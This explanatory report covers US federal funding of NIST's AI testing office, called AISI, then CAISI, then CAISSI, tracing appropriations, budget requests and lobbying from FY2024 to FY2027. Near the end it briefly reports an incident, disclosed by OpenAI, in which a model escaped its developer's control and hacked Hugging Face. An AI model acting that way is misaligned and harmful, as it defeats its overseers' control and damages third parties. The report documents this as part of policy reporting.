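# Federal Funding of the US AI Safety Institute and Its Successors, CAISI and CAISSI

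## The institute and how federal money reaches it

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the US government office that tests advanced artificial intelligence systems for national security risks. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress allots it $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The executive branch set up the office within NIST, and no law establishes it. Congress funds it through a line in the documents that accompany NIST's spending bills.

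CAISSI is the office's third name. The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute (AISI) at an AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute* gives both dates. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the second name, and its president, Brad Carson, said lawmakers now had to give the centre enough resources and authority for its mission.

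The third name, CAISSI, follows from an executive order in which President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence", or SI. Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, described NASA hurrying to change its communications and digital systems to match. NIST had also retitled its topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), by 30 September 2026. Reuters was using the name CAISSI by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Budget papers from before that autumn use the older names for the same office.

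Since at least 2025, the institute's tasks have changed less than its names suggest. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the AI industry's main government contact. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations of what their systems can do, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour, helps to write voluntary standards, and argues abroad against foreign rules that it considers burdensome for American technology. These tasks do not give it the power to make a company hand over a model.

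The institute recently assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download. On 24 November, the institute asked for public comment on the draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("Uplift" means how much a person gains at a task from having AI help.) On 8 November, ABC News had reported that the institute lacked a permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking since August why its reports on particular systems had stopped. The draft guidance addresses only part of that complaint, because it covers methods and reports no test of a particular system.

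### NIST's three accounts

Congress gives NIST its regular funding through three accounts, each with its own purpose. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a hearing briefing paper from the House Science Committee, describes them. The sums here are for fiscal year (FY) 2026. A federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends.

Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) is the largest account, at $1,249.2 million. It pays for the laboratories, their staff and the work on standards. Construction of Research Facilities, at $385.9 million, pays for building, maintenance and repairs at NIST's sites in Colorado, Hawaii and Maryland. Industrial Technology Services, at $212.0 million, supports manufacturing outside the agency. Of that, $175.0 million goes to a network of centres that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers,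 and $37.0 million goes to a set of research institutes called Manufacturing USA.

The institute's $10 million comes from STRS and makes up 0.8 percent of that account. It is also a minority of NIST's AI funding. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56.0 million for AI in FY2026, within a budget programme that also covers quantum science and biotechnology. In slides for a March meeting, NIST (2026) showed its AI programmes as divided between the institute and the Information Technology Laboratory, an older and permanent part of the agency. The organization charts at the front of the FY2027 submission include that laboratory and the others, but not the institute.

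NIST's headline total overstates what the agency itself has to spend, because it includes community projects, which are sums that members of Congress direct to named outside recipients. In FY2026 these projects took up $405.3 million of STRS and $257.9 million of the construction account, or 36 percent of everything Congress gave NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by the agency's budget and policy directors, separates community projects from the rest of NIST's funding. NIST's total rose 60 percent, from $1,157.0 million in FY2025 to $1,847.1 million in FY2026. Without community projects it rose 2 percent, and the laboratory money within STRS, on which the institute depends, fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

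### From proposal to spending

Congress ordinarily passes two kinds of law for an agency. An authorization creates an agency or programme, or sets a sum that Congress may later provide for it. An appropriation lets the agency spend money from the Treasury. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy has both. A 1976 act established it and listed its director's duties, and the yearly spending bill gives it about $8 million. The institute's budget is larger, but its legal basis is much weaker because it has only an appropriation to draw on and no authorization of its own.

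The appropriation comes through the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill, one of the regular spending bills that Congress is supposed to pass every year. Besides NIST, the bill funds agencies including the Justice Department, NASA and the Census Bureau. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) puts the FY2026 total at $82.6 billion, so about one dollar in every 8,300 goes to the institute.

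The institute's federal funding starts as a proposal inside NIST, more than a year before anyone can spend it. NIST sends its plan to the Commerce Department, which adjusts it to the secretary's priorities and passes it to the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office. The stages overlap, so NIST works on several budget years at once. In June 2026, Gates and Szakal were reporting on the FY2026 money, following the FY2027 request through Congress and preparing the plan for FY2028.

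The president then sends Congress a budget request. The request has no legal force, but it commits the administration to a specific amount, which the agency justifies in a long volume of text and tables. For FY2027, NIST asked for $16 million on top of what it called an existing base of $11 million for the institute, and for 34 more positions in its AI work.

Next, the House and Senate appropriations committees each write their own CJS bill, which contains the large sums, and an accompanying report with instructions for dividing them. In the House, the committee's chief sponsor filed *H.R. 8845* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 15 May 2026. The committee recommended $1 billion for STRS, and in its report, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (House Appropriations Committee, 2026), it set aside "up to $15,000,000" of that for the institute.

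Negotiators from the two chambers then agree on a final act and publish an explanatory statement that replaces the two reports. The FY2026 act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), appropriates its sums "out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated". The institute's $10 million is in the explanatory statement, which is not part of the act's text but which agencies normally follow.

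Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending, quotes that statement as providing "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement, and within that "up to $10,000,000" for the institute. The first figure is a minimum and the second is a maximum. NIST would therefore break with the statement if it spent $50 million on AI, but it could spend only $4 million on the institute as long as its total AI spending still reached $55 million.

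After the president signs, the agency draws up a spending plan, which the executive branch reviews and the appropriations committees expect to see. The last stage is obligation, a binding commitment to pay, such as a signed contract or a grant award. Obligations in a given year can differ widely from appropriations. NIST had $51.0 million for AI in FY2025 and obligated $38.2 million of it, about three-quarters. For FY2026 it expected to obligate $70.0 million, more than the $56.0 million in new money, because unspent STRS funds carry over. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they do not show how much of its own $10 million the institute has used.

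NIST has some freedom to move money during the year. Moving it between purposes within one account is called reprogramming. Under the rules in the FY2027 House bill, an agency must write to the CJS subcommittees of both chambers at least 30 days before it adds more than $500,000 or 5 percent, whichever is less, to an existing programme. On a $10 million line, both limits are $500,000. NIST would have to send a letter before shifting $600,000 from fire research to the institute, assuming the committees treat the institute as a separate programme. Moving construction money into the institute would be a transfer between accounts, for which NIST needs permission in law.

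The same rules require an agency to send a letter when it reorganizes or renames an office, so they would cover a change like the one from CAISI to CAISSI. NIST sent the subcommittees such a letter on 8 April 2026 about a reorganization, which its proposed chart shows in the semiconductor offices.

All of this assumes that Congress finishes on time. If no bill has passed by 1 October, agencies without an appropriation must stop most of their work in a shutdown, unless Congress passes a continuing resolution. This is a stopgap law that usually funds agencies at the previous year's rate and doesn't allow them to start anything new.

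FY2026 had a 43-day shutdown and then a continuing resolution that ran to 30 January, according to *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) from COSSA, an association of social science organizations. The president signed the regular appropriations act on 23 January 2026, when almost a third of the fiscal year had passed. An office that wants to hire scarce specialists or sign a year-long computing contract has to do so in the remaining months.

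For FY2027, Congress avoided a shutdown by going straight to a stopgap. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) reported that the House gave final approval on 1 September to a continuing resolution that lasts until 11 December 2026, after the midterm elections. Under a typical stopgap, neither the president's figure for the institute nor the House committee's larger ceiling takes effect.

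### The institute's line by fiscal year

| Fiscal year | President's request | What Congress provided | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 (AISI) | None; the request came before the institute existed | Up to $10 million | Ceiling in the explanatory statement |
| FY2025 (AISI, then CAISI) | An increase | No new line; FY2024 rate continued | Continuing resolution for the full year |
| FY2026 (CAISI) | AI research funding maintained | Up to $10 million, within at least $55 million for all NIST AI work | Ceiling inside a floor, in the explanatory statement |
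| FY2027 (CAISI, then CAISSI) | $27 million | No full-year sum by early December 2026; House committee proposed up to $15 million | Continuing resolution to 11 December 2026 |

The first row dates from March 2024, when Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced the money in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. The sum has not grown since, though prices and the workload have. Congress has not set a minimum funding level for the institute itself in any of the four years.

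Two of the figures differ between sources. NIST gives the institute's existing base as $11 million, while the explanatory statement gives $10 million. The formal FY2027 request is $27 million, but the June slides by Gates and Szakal give $28 million. The extra million probably comes from counting the whole $17.0 million increase in NIST's AI budget as the institute's, when $0.9 million of it only covers the rising cost of existing AI work.

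The House Appropriations Committee's $15 million is a 50 percent increase, but the committee directed NIST to use part of it to fund a new grant programme for hardware security and for ways to verify where AI chips are. The committee did not say how much should go to the grants, so the amount left for testing AI systems could be anywhere from well above $10 million to below it.

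## How Congress provided the first $10 million

### Four months without a budget line

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute on 1 November 2023, one month into FY2024, with no new funding. Congress had not yet passed that year's Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) appropriations bill, and NIST was operating under continuing resolutions. In its FY2025 budget submission, NIST (2024) still listed STRS, its research account, at $953.0 million for FY2024, the same as in FY2023.

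A stopgap normally bars new activities, so the institute probably began as an extension of AI work NIST was already funding. NIST had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023 and started a public working group on generative AI that June. The institute's first steps were also cheap. *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024) reports that NIST held a workshop in November, published a request for information in December and announced the members of a supporting consortium in February.

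Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's director on 7 February 2024, and the institute published its vision paper on 21 May. The chairman of the House Science Committee asked why the paper had taken so long. NIST (2024) answered in writing that the institute had needed the time to build its team, consult outsiders and revise drafts.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had given NIST a series of deadlines, which Tabassi listed as running from June 2024 to January 2025. They covered guidance on attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, methods for identifying AI-generated content, and a plan for international standards. NIST had to do this work whether or not Congress funded an institute. As late as March 2024, officials had disclosed little about where the institute's money would come from, according to Kowatek's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces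 $10 million*, a repost of a VentureBeat article.

### The senators' letter

On 5 January 2024, Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell asked for $10 million to establish the institute. They wrote to Jeanne Shaheen and Jerry Moran, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate subcommittee that drafts the CJS bill. Two days later, congressional leaders agreed on overall spending for the rest of the year, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reported.

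The letter, which the Office of Senator Todd Young (2024) published, is mostly about American leadership. The senators called the institute "a pivotal and cost-effective strategy" for keeping the country ahead in AI. They noted that 28 countries and the European Union had backed a joint declaration on AI safety at the British summit, and argued that the institute would show American commitment to working with them. They also wanted AI to reflect "shared democratic values" and support American industry, and hoped the institute would help educate the public. They mentioned "potential challenges and risks" without giving an example.

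The senators said NIST would use the $10 million to hire experts in capability evaluation and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), help form a joint research centre for evaluation methods and safety research, and support the consortium. They did not divide the sum among these uses or estimate the institute's costs in later years.

The senators also did not say whether Congress should raise NIST's budget by $10 million or set aside $10 million within it. In their letter, the word "additional" refers only to staff. Nextgov nevertheless read the request as one for extra money, and the senators may well have meant that. In the House, Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, did ask for an additional $10 million. Stevens later said the request "wasn't granted", according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety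 Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*.

### "Up to $10 million"

The appropriations committees released their final CJS bill on 3 March 2024. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), President Biden signed it on 9 March as part of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024. More than five months of the fiscal year had already passed.

The wording that provides "up to $10 million" to establish the institute is in the explanatory statement, not in the act. Patty Murray, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, submitted the statement on 5 March, and it appears in the Congressional Record as *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray* (2024). Section 4 of the act gives it "the same effect" on the allocation of funds as a statement from a conference committee, the panel that formally settles differences between the House and Senate.

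Congress could have tied the figure more closely to the law, as it did for Army construction. The text of U.S. Congress' *H.R. 4366*, the bill that became the act, requires $522.2 million to go to particular Army projects "in the amounts, specified in the table" in the explanatory statement. It has no such clause for the institute. NIST received a lump sum of $1,080.0 million for STRS, and only the ceiling in the statement indicates the institute's share.

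The senators who had written in January praised the "$10 million in initial funding" in *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), from the Office of Senator Todd Young. They repeated their list of uses for the money but left out the words "up to". The money may also have had to cover more than they had proposed. MeriTalk's *Commerce, NIST Seeing Haircuts in FY2024 Spending Bill* described the same $10 million as paying for both the institute and NIST's duties under the executive order.

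### A share of a smaller research budget

The $10 million was to come from other work in NIST's research account, which was shrinking. In slides from June 2024, Szakal, then acting director of NIST's Program Coordination Office, showed research funding falling from $890 million to $857 million. The next line was "Reprogram up to $10M of the $857M for U.S. AI Safety Institute".

The table uses the more exact figures from later in the same slides and assumes that NIST gave the institute the full $10 million.

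| STRS, in millions of dollars | FY2023 | FY2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST research, including the institute | 890.5 | 857.2 | −33.3 (−3.7%) |
| The institute, at most | 0 | 10.0 | +10.0 |
| All other NIST research, at least | 890.5 | 847.2 | −43.3 (−4.9%) |
| Community projects | 62.5 | 222.8 | +160.3 (+256%) |
| Whole account | 953.0 | 1,080.0 | +127.0 (+13.3%) |

Other NIST research thus had up to $43.3 million less than the year before, a fall of 4.9 percent (4.8 percent using the rounded figures of $890 million and $857 million). Most of the loss, $33.3 million, came from Congress's cut to the research budget. The institute accounts for at most $10 million, or 23 percent of the loss.

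Even that share may be too high, because the senators expected the institute to build on existing NIST work, and some of its $10 million may have paid for AI research the agency would have done anyway. On the other hand, the sum leaves out rising costs. In its FY2025 submission, NIST asked for $26.0 million in inflation adjustments for this account alone.

The cut is not visible in the account's total because STRS as a whole grew by 13 percent, with all of the growth in community projects.

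### Where the cuts fell

The act came so late that NIST had already committed much of the year's money and could not spread the cut evenly. It told the committee that it had to find the savings outside its payroll, in grants, contracts and travel that it had not yet paid for or promised. NIST took $12.3 million of the $33 million from grants and similar awards.

NIST also tried to protect the areas that Congress had named as priorities, which meant taking more from the others. Szakal listed 16 fields and activities that would keep their FY2023 funding, including quantum science, cybersecurity, biotechnology and forensic science research.

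Forensic science was one of the protected areas on Szakal's list, but NIST still cancelled the final year of funding for the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence, a group of universities led by Iowa State. NIST had supported the centre for nine years and had planned to give it $3.8 million for a tenth. It told the committee that the decision was "solely due to budgetary reductions" and did not reflect on the centre's work.

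NIST did not say that the forensic centre lost its final year of funding because of the AI institute. The institute's $10 million would have covered the centre's $3.8 million, but NIST faced a $33 million shortfall even without the institute. One can conclude only that the institute made the shortfall larger.

The research budget also had to cover another new expense besides the institute. In early 2024, NIST was behind on the National Vulnerability Database, the government's catalogue of security flaws in software. After the act passed, the agency made up to $8.5 million a year available to deal with the backlog, nearly as much as the ceiling for the institute. It paid for this by cutting back university grants, travel to standards meetings and work on government identity cards.

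*NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (Taylor, 2024) reports that NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told the House Science Committee in May that the agency had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and cut back some programmes. The freeze was awkward for the institute because its supporters had put extra staff first among its needs. The institute still built a team, which Kelly described in June as including people from leading AI companies, universities and government, with offices in San Francisco and Washington.

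### Down payment or extra burden

According to Senate Democrats, Schumer said he had fought for the money and called it a "strong down payment" that would help carry out the executive order. "Down payment" suggests that larger sums would follow, but the first $10 million came with no commitment to a larger second payment, and none has followed.

In FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases*, a Democratic staff member of the House Science Committee said that other NIST research might have to shrink to make room for the institute. The staffer added that Congress had never before cut the research funding in this account. According to the article, a bipartisan group of lawmakers had instead wanted an additional $10 million.

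A Senate Republican aide replied that NIST had received a large increase in FY2023 and still had more research money than in FY2022. That is a fair answer to the criticism that Congress was underfunding NIST, but it does not address the narrower complaint that NIST had to pay for a new institute by doing less other work.

Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024) reported that NIST had asked for a total of $1.63 billion and received $1.46 billion. NIST's construction account also shrank, while the executive order and the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, were adding to the agency's work. The Computing Research Association's *FY24 Budget Update* (2024) welcomed the institute's $10 million but called it "fairly cold comfort" given such budgets.

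Some Republicans shared the concern about overload. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, who chaired the House Science Committee, praised NIST's AI work at the May hearing. But he also said the agency's resources were "spread exceptionally thin" and that new responsibilities might distract it from its core programmes, Taylor reported. In March, he had been disappointed with the funding levels but had defended them as a difficult choice that tight budgets require. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, blamed House Republicans for forcing a choice between the cuts and a shutdown.

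The budget was tight because of a deal Congress made in June 2023. The deal loosened the limit on federal borrowing and, in return, capped most non-defence spending in FY2024 at close to the FY2023 level, as MeriTalk explained. The caps did not set the amount for NIST's laboratories. Within STRS, Congress added $160.3 million for community projects, almost five times what it took from research.

That comparison needs some care, though, because community projects in the construction account fell by more, and across NIST they dropped from $394.8 million to $303.0 million. Congress also had no obligation to give the laboratories the money it did not spend on projects. Still, $10 million was small beside either total, and appropriators could probably have found it without cutting existing research if they had considered it important enough.

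### How much NIST spent in FY2024

There seems to be no public figure for how much of the $10 million NIST spent that year. The White House budget office releases an agency's money in stages through a document called an apportionment. The FY2024 apportionment for NIST's research account, published by OpenOMB as *Scientific and Technical Research and Services*, has separate lines for community projects and semiconductor programmes, but none for the institute's $10 million. That money was presumably part of the $970.6 million that the budget office released for general use over the four quarters.

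NIST also did not have to spend all the money by 30 September 2024, because unspent STRS funds carry over. The agency had entered FY2024 with $145.7 million in unspent regular funds and could have carried part of the institute's share into FY2025.

A second $10 million makes the institute's funding harder to trace. In July 2024, the institute won an award of that amount from the Technology Modernization Fund, a pool of federal money for improving the government's own technology. GSA justified the award in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) by saying that federal agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them. The institute was to build tools for that purpose, test models and issue guidance.

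The Technology Modernization Fund's award was separate from the $10 million in the spending bill. The fund's undated status page, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, lists obligations of $6,229,842, but that figure covers only the award. The apportionment shows that $5.7 million of the award reached NIST's account during FY2024.

Together, the two sources gave the institute access to as much as $20 million, twice what the senators had requested. Stevens welcomed the award but called it a one-time grant, and told FedScoop that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations".

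Some of the original $10 million may also have gone to Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2024, NIST awarded the university $6 million for a cooperative research centre on AI, which sounds much like the joint research centre in the senators' letter. If NIST paid for it out of the institute's share, the award used up 60 percent of the $10 million ceiling. But NIST also funds AI research outside the institute, so the award may not have come from that money.

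## Requests for more money and what Congress provided

### FY2025: a large request and a full-year stopgap

For FY2025, the Biden administration asked Congress for $47.7 million more for AI research, standards and testing at NIST. The increase was almost five times the AI Safety Institute's first budget line and nearly as large as the $51.0 million NIST otherwise had for AI that year.

The request was for NIST's AI work in general, so it is unclear how much of the increase the institute would have received. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), a science policy group, described the request in a press release as money for that work "including through" the new institute. If Congress had granted the full increase and kept the existing $10 million, the institute could have received between $10 million and $57.7 million.

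On 23 April 2024, more than 80 organizations wrote to the leaders of the appropriations committees and CJS subcommittees in both chambers to support the request. Five groups led the letter: the federation; Americans for Responsible Innovation; the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI; Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology policy; and BSA, a software trade association.

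Many of the signatories agree on little else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has argued for years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, signed alongside Palantir, Mastercard and the National Retail Federation. The American Civil Liberties Union, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon also signed, but Google, Meta and Anthropic did not sign under their own names.

Such a mixed group could probably agree because they were asking for better measurement. In the letter, which the Federation of American Scientists published, they called standards, test methods and objective evaluation "prerequisites for any effective AI governance framework". Companies that want light rules and campaigners who want strict ones can both accept that without saying what the rules should be.

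The signatories also warned that the FY2024 cuts had reduced NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent, which made its work on AI more difficult, and that researchers in decaying buildings were losing time to makeshift fixes. The 10 percent figure is fair for the agency as a whole, but that budget includes money for construction and community projects. NIST's own research money, which pays for the AI work, had fallen by 3.7 percent.

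Congress never decided on the request. It passed no regular CJS bill for FY2025, so any amounts the House and Senate committees had proposed for the institute did not take effect. In March 2025, it passed a full-year continuing resolution instead.

The FY2025 continuing resolution kept NIST's own research money at its FY2024 level of $857.2 million but dropped the $222.8 million for community projects in the same account. It did not set an amount for the institute, because a continuing resolution sets the rate for whole accounts and the institute has never had its own. The explanatory statement for FY2024 had included a line giving the institute $10 million, but Congress wrote no new line for FY2025.

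In a year like that, the agency's spending plan matters more than usual, because Congress gives no new instructions on how to divide the lump sum. Budget slides that NIST presented in 2025 show that the agency receives the money only after Congress approves the plan. The institute again received $10 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, which gives the same sum for FY2024, FY2025 and FY2026.

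The institute also seems to have received extra money in FY2025. NIST's FY2027 submission lists a $4.3 million transfer in FY2025 from the General Services Administration (GSA) for "IT modernization". GSA runs the Technology Modernization Fund, which awarded the institute $10 million in 2024. The institute received $5.7 million of that award in FY2024, and the $4.3 million is almost certainly the rest, since the two transfers add up to exactly $10 million.

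If so, the institute had up to $15.7 million in new money in FY2024 and up to $14.3 million in FY2025. NIST listed no transfer from GSA for FY2026. The institute's new money therefore fell by about a third over two years, even though the amount listed for it in the spending documents stayed the same.

The full-year resolution was still in force in June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI. Money that Congress first provided to establish an AI Safety Institute continued to fund the renamed office, and Congress did not have to vote on the change.

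### FY2026: $55 million for NIST's AI work, $10 million for the institute

For FY2026, the Trump administration proposed maintaining NIST's AI research while cutting STRS as a whole by about $100 million. Congress rejected the cut. House and Senate negotiators released their agreement on 5 January 2026, and both chambers passed it by wide margins within ten days.

According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, that agreement provides up to $10 million "to expand on NIST's AI efforts" through the institute, although the ceiling is the same as two years earlier. The stated purpose, "to advance AI research, standards, and testing", is the one the 2024 coalition gave for President Biden's $47.7 million request. The president and the institute's name have changed since then, and the ceiling is about a fifth of that request.

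The White House supported the bill in a statement on 7 January, so the administration was evidently content with flat funding for the institute then. Three months later, it asked for almost three times as much.

The statement's $10 million for the institute is part of the $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement. The larger figure is often mistaken for the institute's budget. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026), for example, described $55 million as CAISI's own operating budget and its largest allocation ever, which would mean Congress had increased the institute's budget more than fivefold in a single year.

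Congress provided "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work, but MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* mistakenly reported this minimum as a maximum, "up to $55 million". MacKenzie was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned for the money.

The table lists the institute's funding separately from the rest of NIST's AI work. The totals come from NIST, and the institute's FY2025 figure comes from FedScoop. For FY2026, the table gives both the ceiling in the explanatory statement and the $11 million base that NIST used in its next request.

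| Millions of dollars | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All NIST work on AI | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| The institute | 10 | 10 to 11 | 27 |
| Other NIST work on AI | 41 | 45 to 46 | 46 |
| The institute's share | 20% | 18% to 20% | 37% |

NIST's AI funding grew by $5 million in FY2026, but most or all of the increase went to AI work outside the institute. The FY2027 request would instead give the institute nearly all of the new money and leave the rest of NIST's AI work with just enough to cover rising costs.

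The FY2026 money was also slow to arrive. Congress wanted agencies' spending plans within 45 days of the bill becoming law, which for NIST meant by 9 March 2026. In June, Gates and Szakal presented a timeline that showed the plan under review in the executive branch. Unlike NIST's timeline from the year before, it did not include when Congress would approve the plan or when the money would reach the agency. The plan had therefore probably not been approved by mid-June, with less than four months of the fiscal year left.

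### FY2027: the administration asks for $27 million

The Trump administration first asked for a large increase for the institute in its FY2027 request. The $16,053,000 was the only programme increase in NIST's budget request. The administration proposed cuts to quantum science, biotechnology, cybersecurity and most of the agency's other research.

NIST said it needed the increase because of "rapidly expanding demands" on the institute. It planned to spend $11 million of the new money on rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million was for research and for publishing evaluations of the most advanced models, which NIST described as promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

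The request involves two separate amounts of $11 million, one the institute's existing base and the other new money for rapid testing. The House Science Committee confused them in its briefing paper for a July hearing, which described the requested increase as including "a base of $11 million" for testing. The paper's total of $27 million is correct.

NIST's tables also show how it would spend the $16.1 million. Pay and benefits for the new staff come to $5.1 million, a little under a third. NIST planned for 34 new posts but budgeted for only 25 full-time salaries in the first year, because it assumed hiring would take time. Another $3.0 million was for research contracts, $2.1 million for other services from outside the government, $1.9 million for communications and utilities, and $1.8 million for equipment. The remaining $2.1 million was for grants, supplies, travel and smaller items.

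In return, NIST promised more published reports on advanced AI models. With the increase, it expected to publish eight in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029 instead of five. Over five years, that makes 54 reports instead of 23. If the extra money continued at the same level, it would come to about $2.6 million per additional report, but it would also pay for research and for testing that the institute does not publish, so a report itself would cost less.

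The targets give Congress something to check, but counting reports is a poor way to measure an office like this. One careful test of a dangerous capability may be worth more than ten routine ones, and some of the most important findings may be too sensitive to publish. The institute may miss even the lower target of four reports, since ABC News reported in November 2026 that it had stopped publishing its research.

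### The House, the Senate and another stopgap

The House Appropriations Committee responded on 15 May 2026 with its ceiling of $15 million. The committee was offering at most $5 million more than the FY2026 ceiling of $10 million, less than a third of the increase the administration wanted. Some of that would go to the hardware security grants that the committee added.

The committee could have given the institute more without spending more overall. According to Gates and Szakal's slides, the committee's figure for NIST's laboratories was $725.4 million, $3.8 million below the president's request and $118.5 million below FY2026. The committee divided the money differently from the president. If the institute received the full $15 million, other NIST research would have about $8 million more than under the president's plan.

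That choice is easy to defend, because the laboratories were facing a cut of 14 percent from FY2026 and every extra dollar for the institute would have deepened the cut for everyone else. The institute had the same problem in FY2024, when its first $10 million came out of a shrinking research budget. Its supporters in the administration and Congress have talked mostly about how much the institute needs, and much less about which other NIST work should shrink to pay for it.

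The Senate moved much later. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), has a June date on its cover but a printing date of 12 November. The committee labelled it a draft "in preparation for markup", the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. By the printing date, the institute had been without a settled budget for the first six weeks of the new fiscal year.

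The introduction to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses support for AI research at NIST and two other science agencies, along with quantum science and weather research. It does not commit the committee to a specific sum for the institute.

The Senate's figures for other research agencies are a rough guide to how willing it is to fund research. According to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group for science funding, most of the Senate's proposals for civilian research stayed close to FY2026 levels. The paper notes that the final FY2026 bills had also kept funding roughly level. If negotiators did the same with the institute, its funding would stay near $10 million. But senators can hold a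 large account steady and still double a small line inside it, so the general pattern is weak evidence about the institute's funding.

Meanwhile, the institute is running on a continuing resolution that covers 72 days and expires on 11 December 2026. At $10 million a year, the institute's share for that period is about $2.0 million, compared with $5.3 million at the $27 million a year that the administration requested. The difference matters most for hiring, because a manager who does not know whether next year's budget will be $10 million, $15 million or $27 million can hardly offer permanent jobs to 34 people.

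The University of Washington reported in a federal policy update that appropriators hoped to finish the FY2027 bills in the five-week session after the November elections. If they pass another short stopgap instead, the decision could fall to the new Congress in January, which Democrats will control. Congress could also pass a second full-year continuing resolution, which would probably leave the institute at about $10 million for a fourth year.

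### Who asked for more

The outside campaign for NIST's AI funding has shrunk since 2024. MacKenzie wrote that about two dozen organizations signed a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2025. For FY2027, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its CJS subcommittee on 21 April. Most of the signatories were universities, think tanks and advocacy groups.

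The signatories asked Congress to raise both the $55 million for NIST's AI work and the institute's $10 million. They did not name a figure, even though the administration asked for $27 million that same month. They reused whole passages about NIST's century of experience and the need for public trust from the 2024 letter. They mainly added an appeal to American competitiveness and to the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's list of AI policies.

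OpenAI was one of more than 80 signatories of the 2024 letter asking for more money, but it did not sign the 2026 letter, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon. They may still support the funding, since companies often lobby in other ways. But the letter carries less weight with appropriators without them, because the companies whose models the institute tests are best placed to judge whether its tests are any good.

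Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was the most senior official to speak in favor of more resources. When he testified to the House Science Committee on 22 July 2026, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had sought the extra $10 million for FY2024, asked him whether the institute's resources were adequate. "I think CAISI can certainly benefit from more resources," Kratsios replied.

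Kratsios said the institute needed more money because the experts who can test advanced AI systems could easily earn more at a private company. He wanted the institute to attract them for "tours of duty", meaning a limited period in government, and said that both the recruiting and the testing cost money. He was defending a request that the administration had already made, but his answer put the White House on record in favour of a larger institute, six months after it had supported a bill that kept the money flat.

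Obernolte said an incident that OpenAI had disclosed the day before underscored the urgency of the institute's work. FedScoop reported that OpenAI had lost control of a model, which then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and tools. Obernolte also thought the institute would eventually need close to $100 million a year, five times the amount in his bill to give it a basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the committee had approved that bill in June.

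Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, also favoured more money. The institute therefore had support from both parties and the White House, but the Science Committee writes authorizations and does not control the money. The appropriators had set their $15 million ceiling two months before Kratsios testified, and by then only the Senate or the final negotiations could raise it.

### Reasons for holding the line flat

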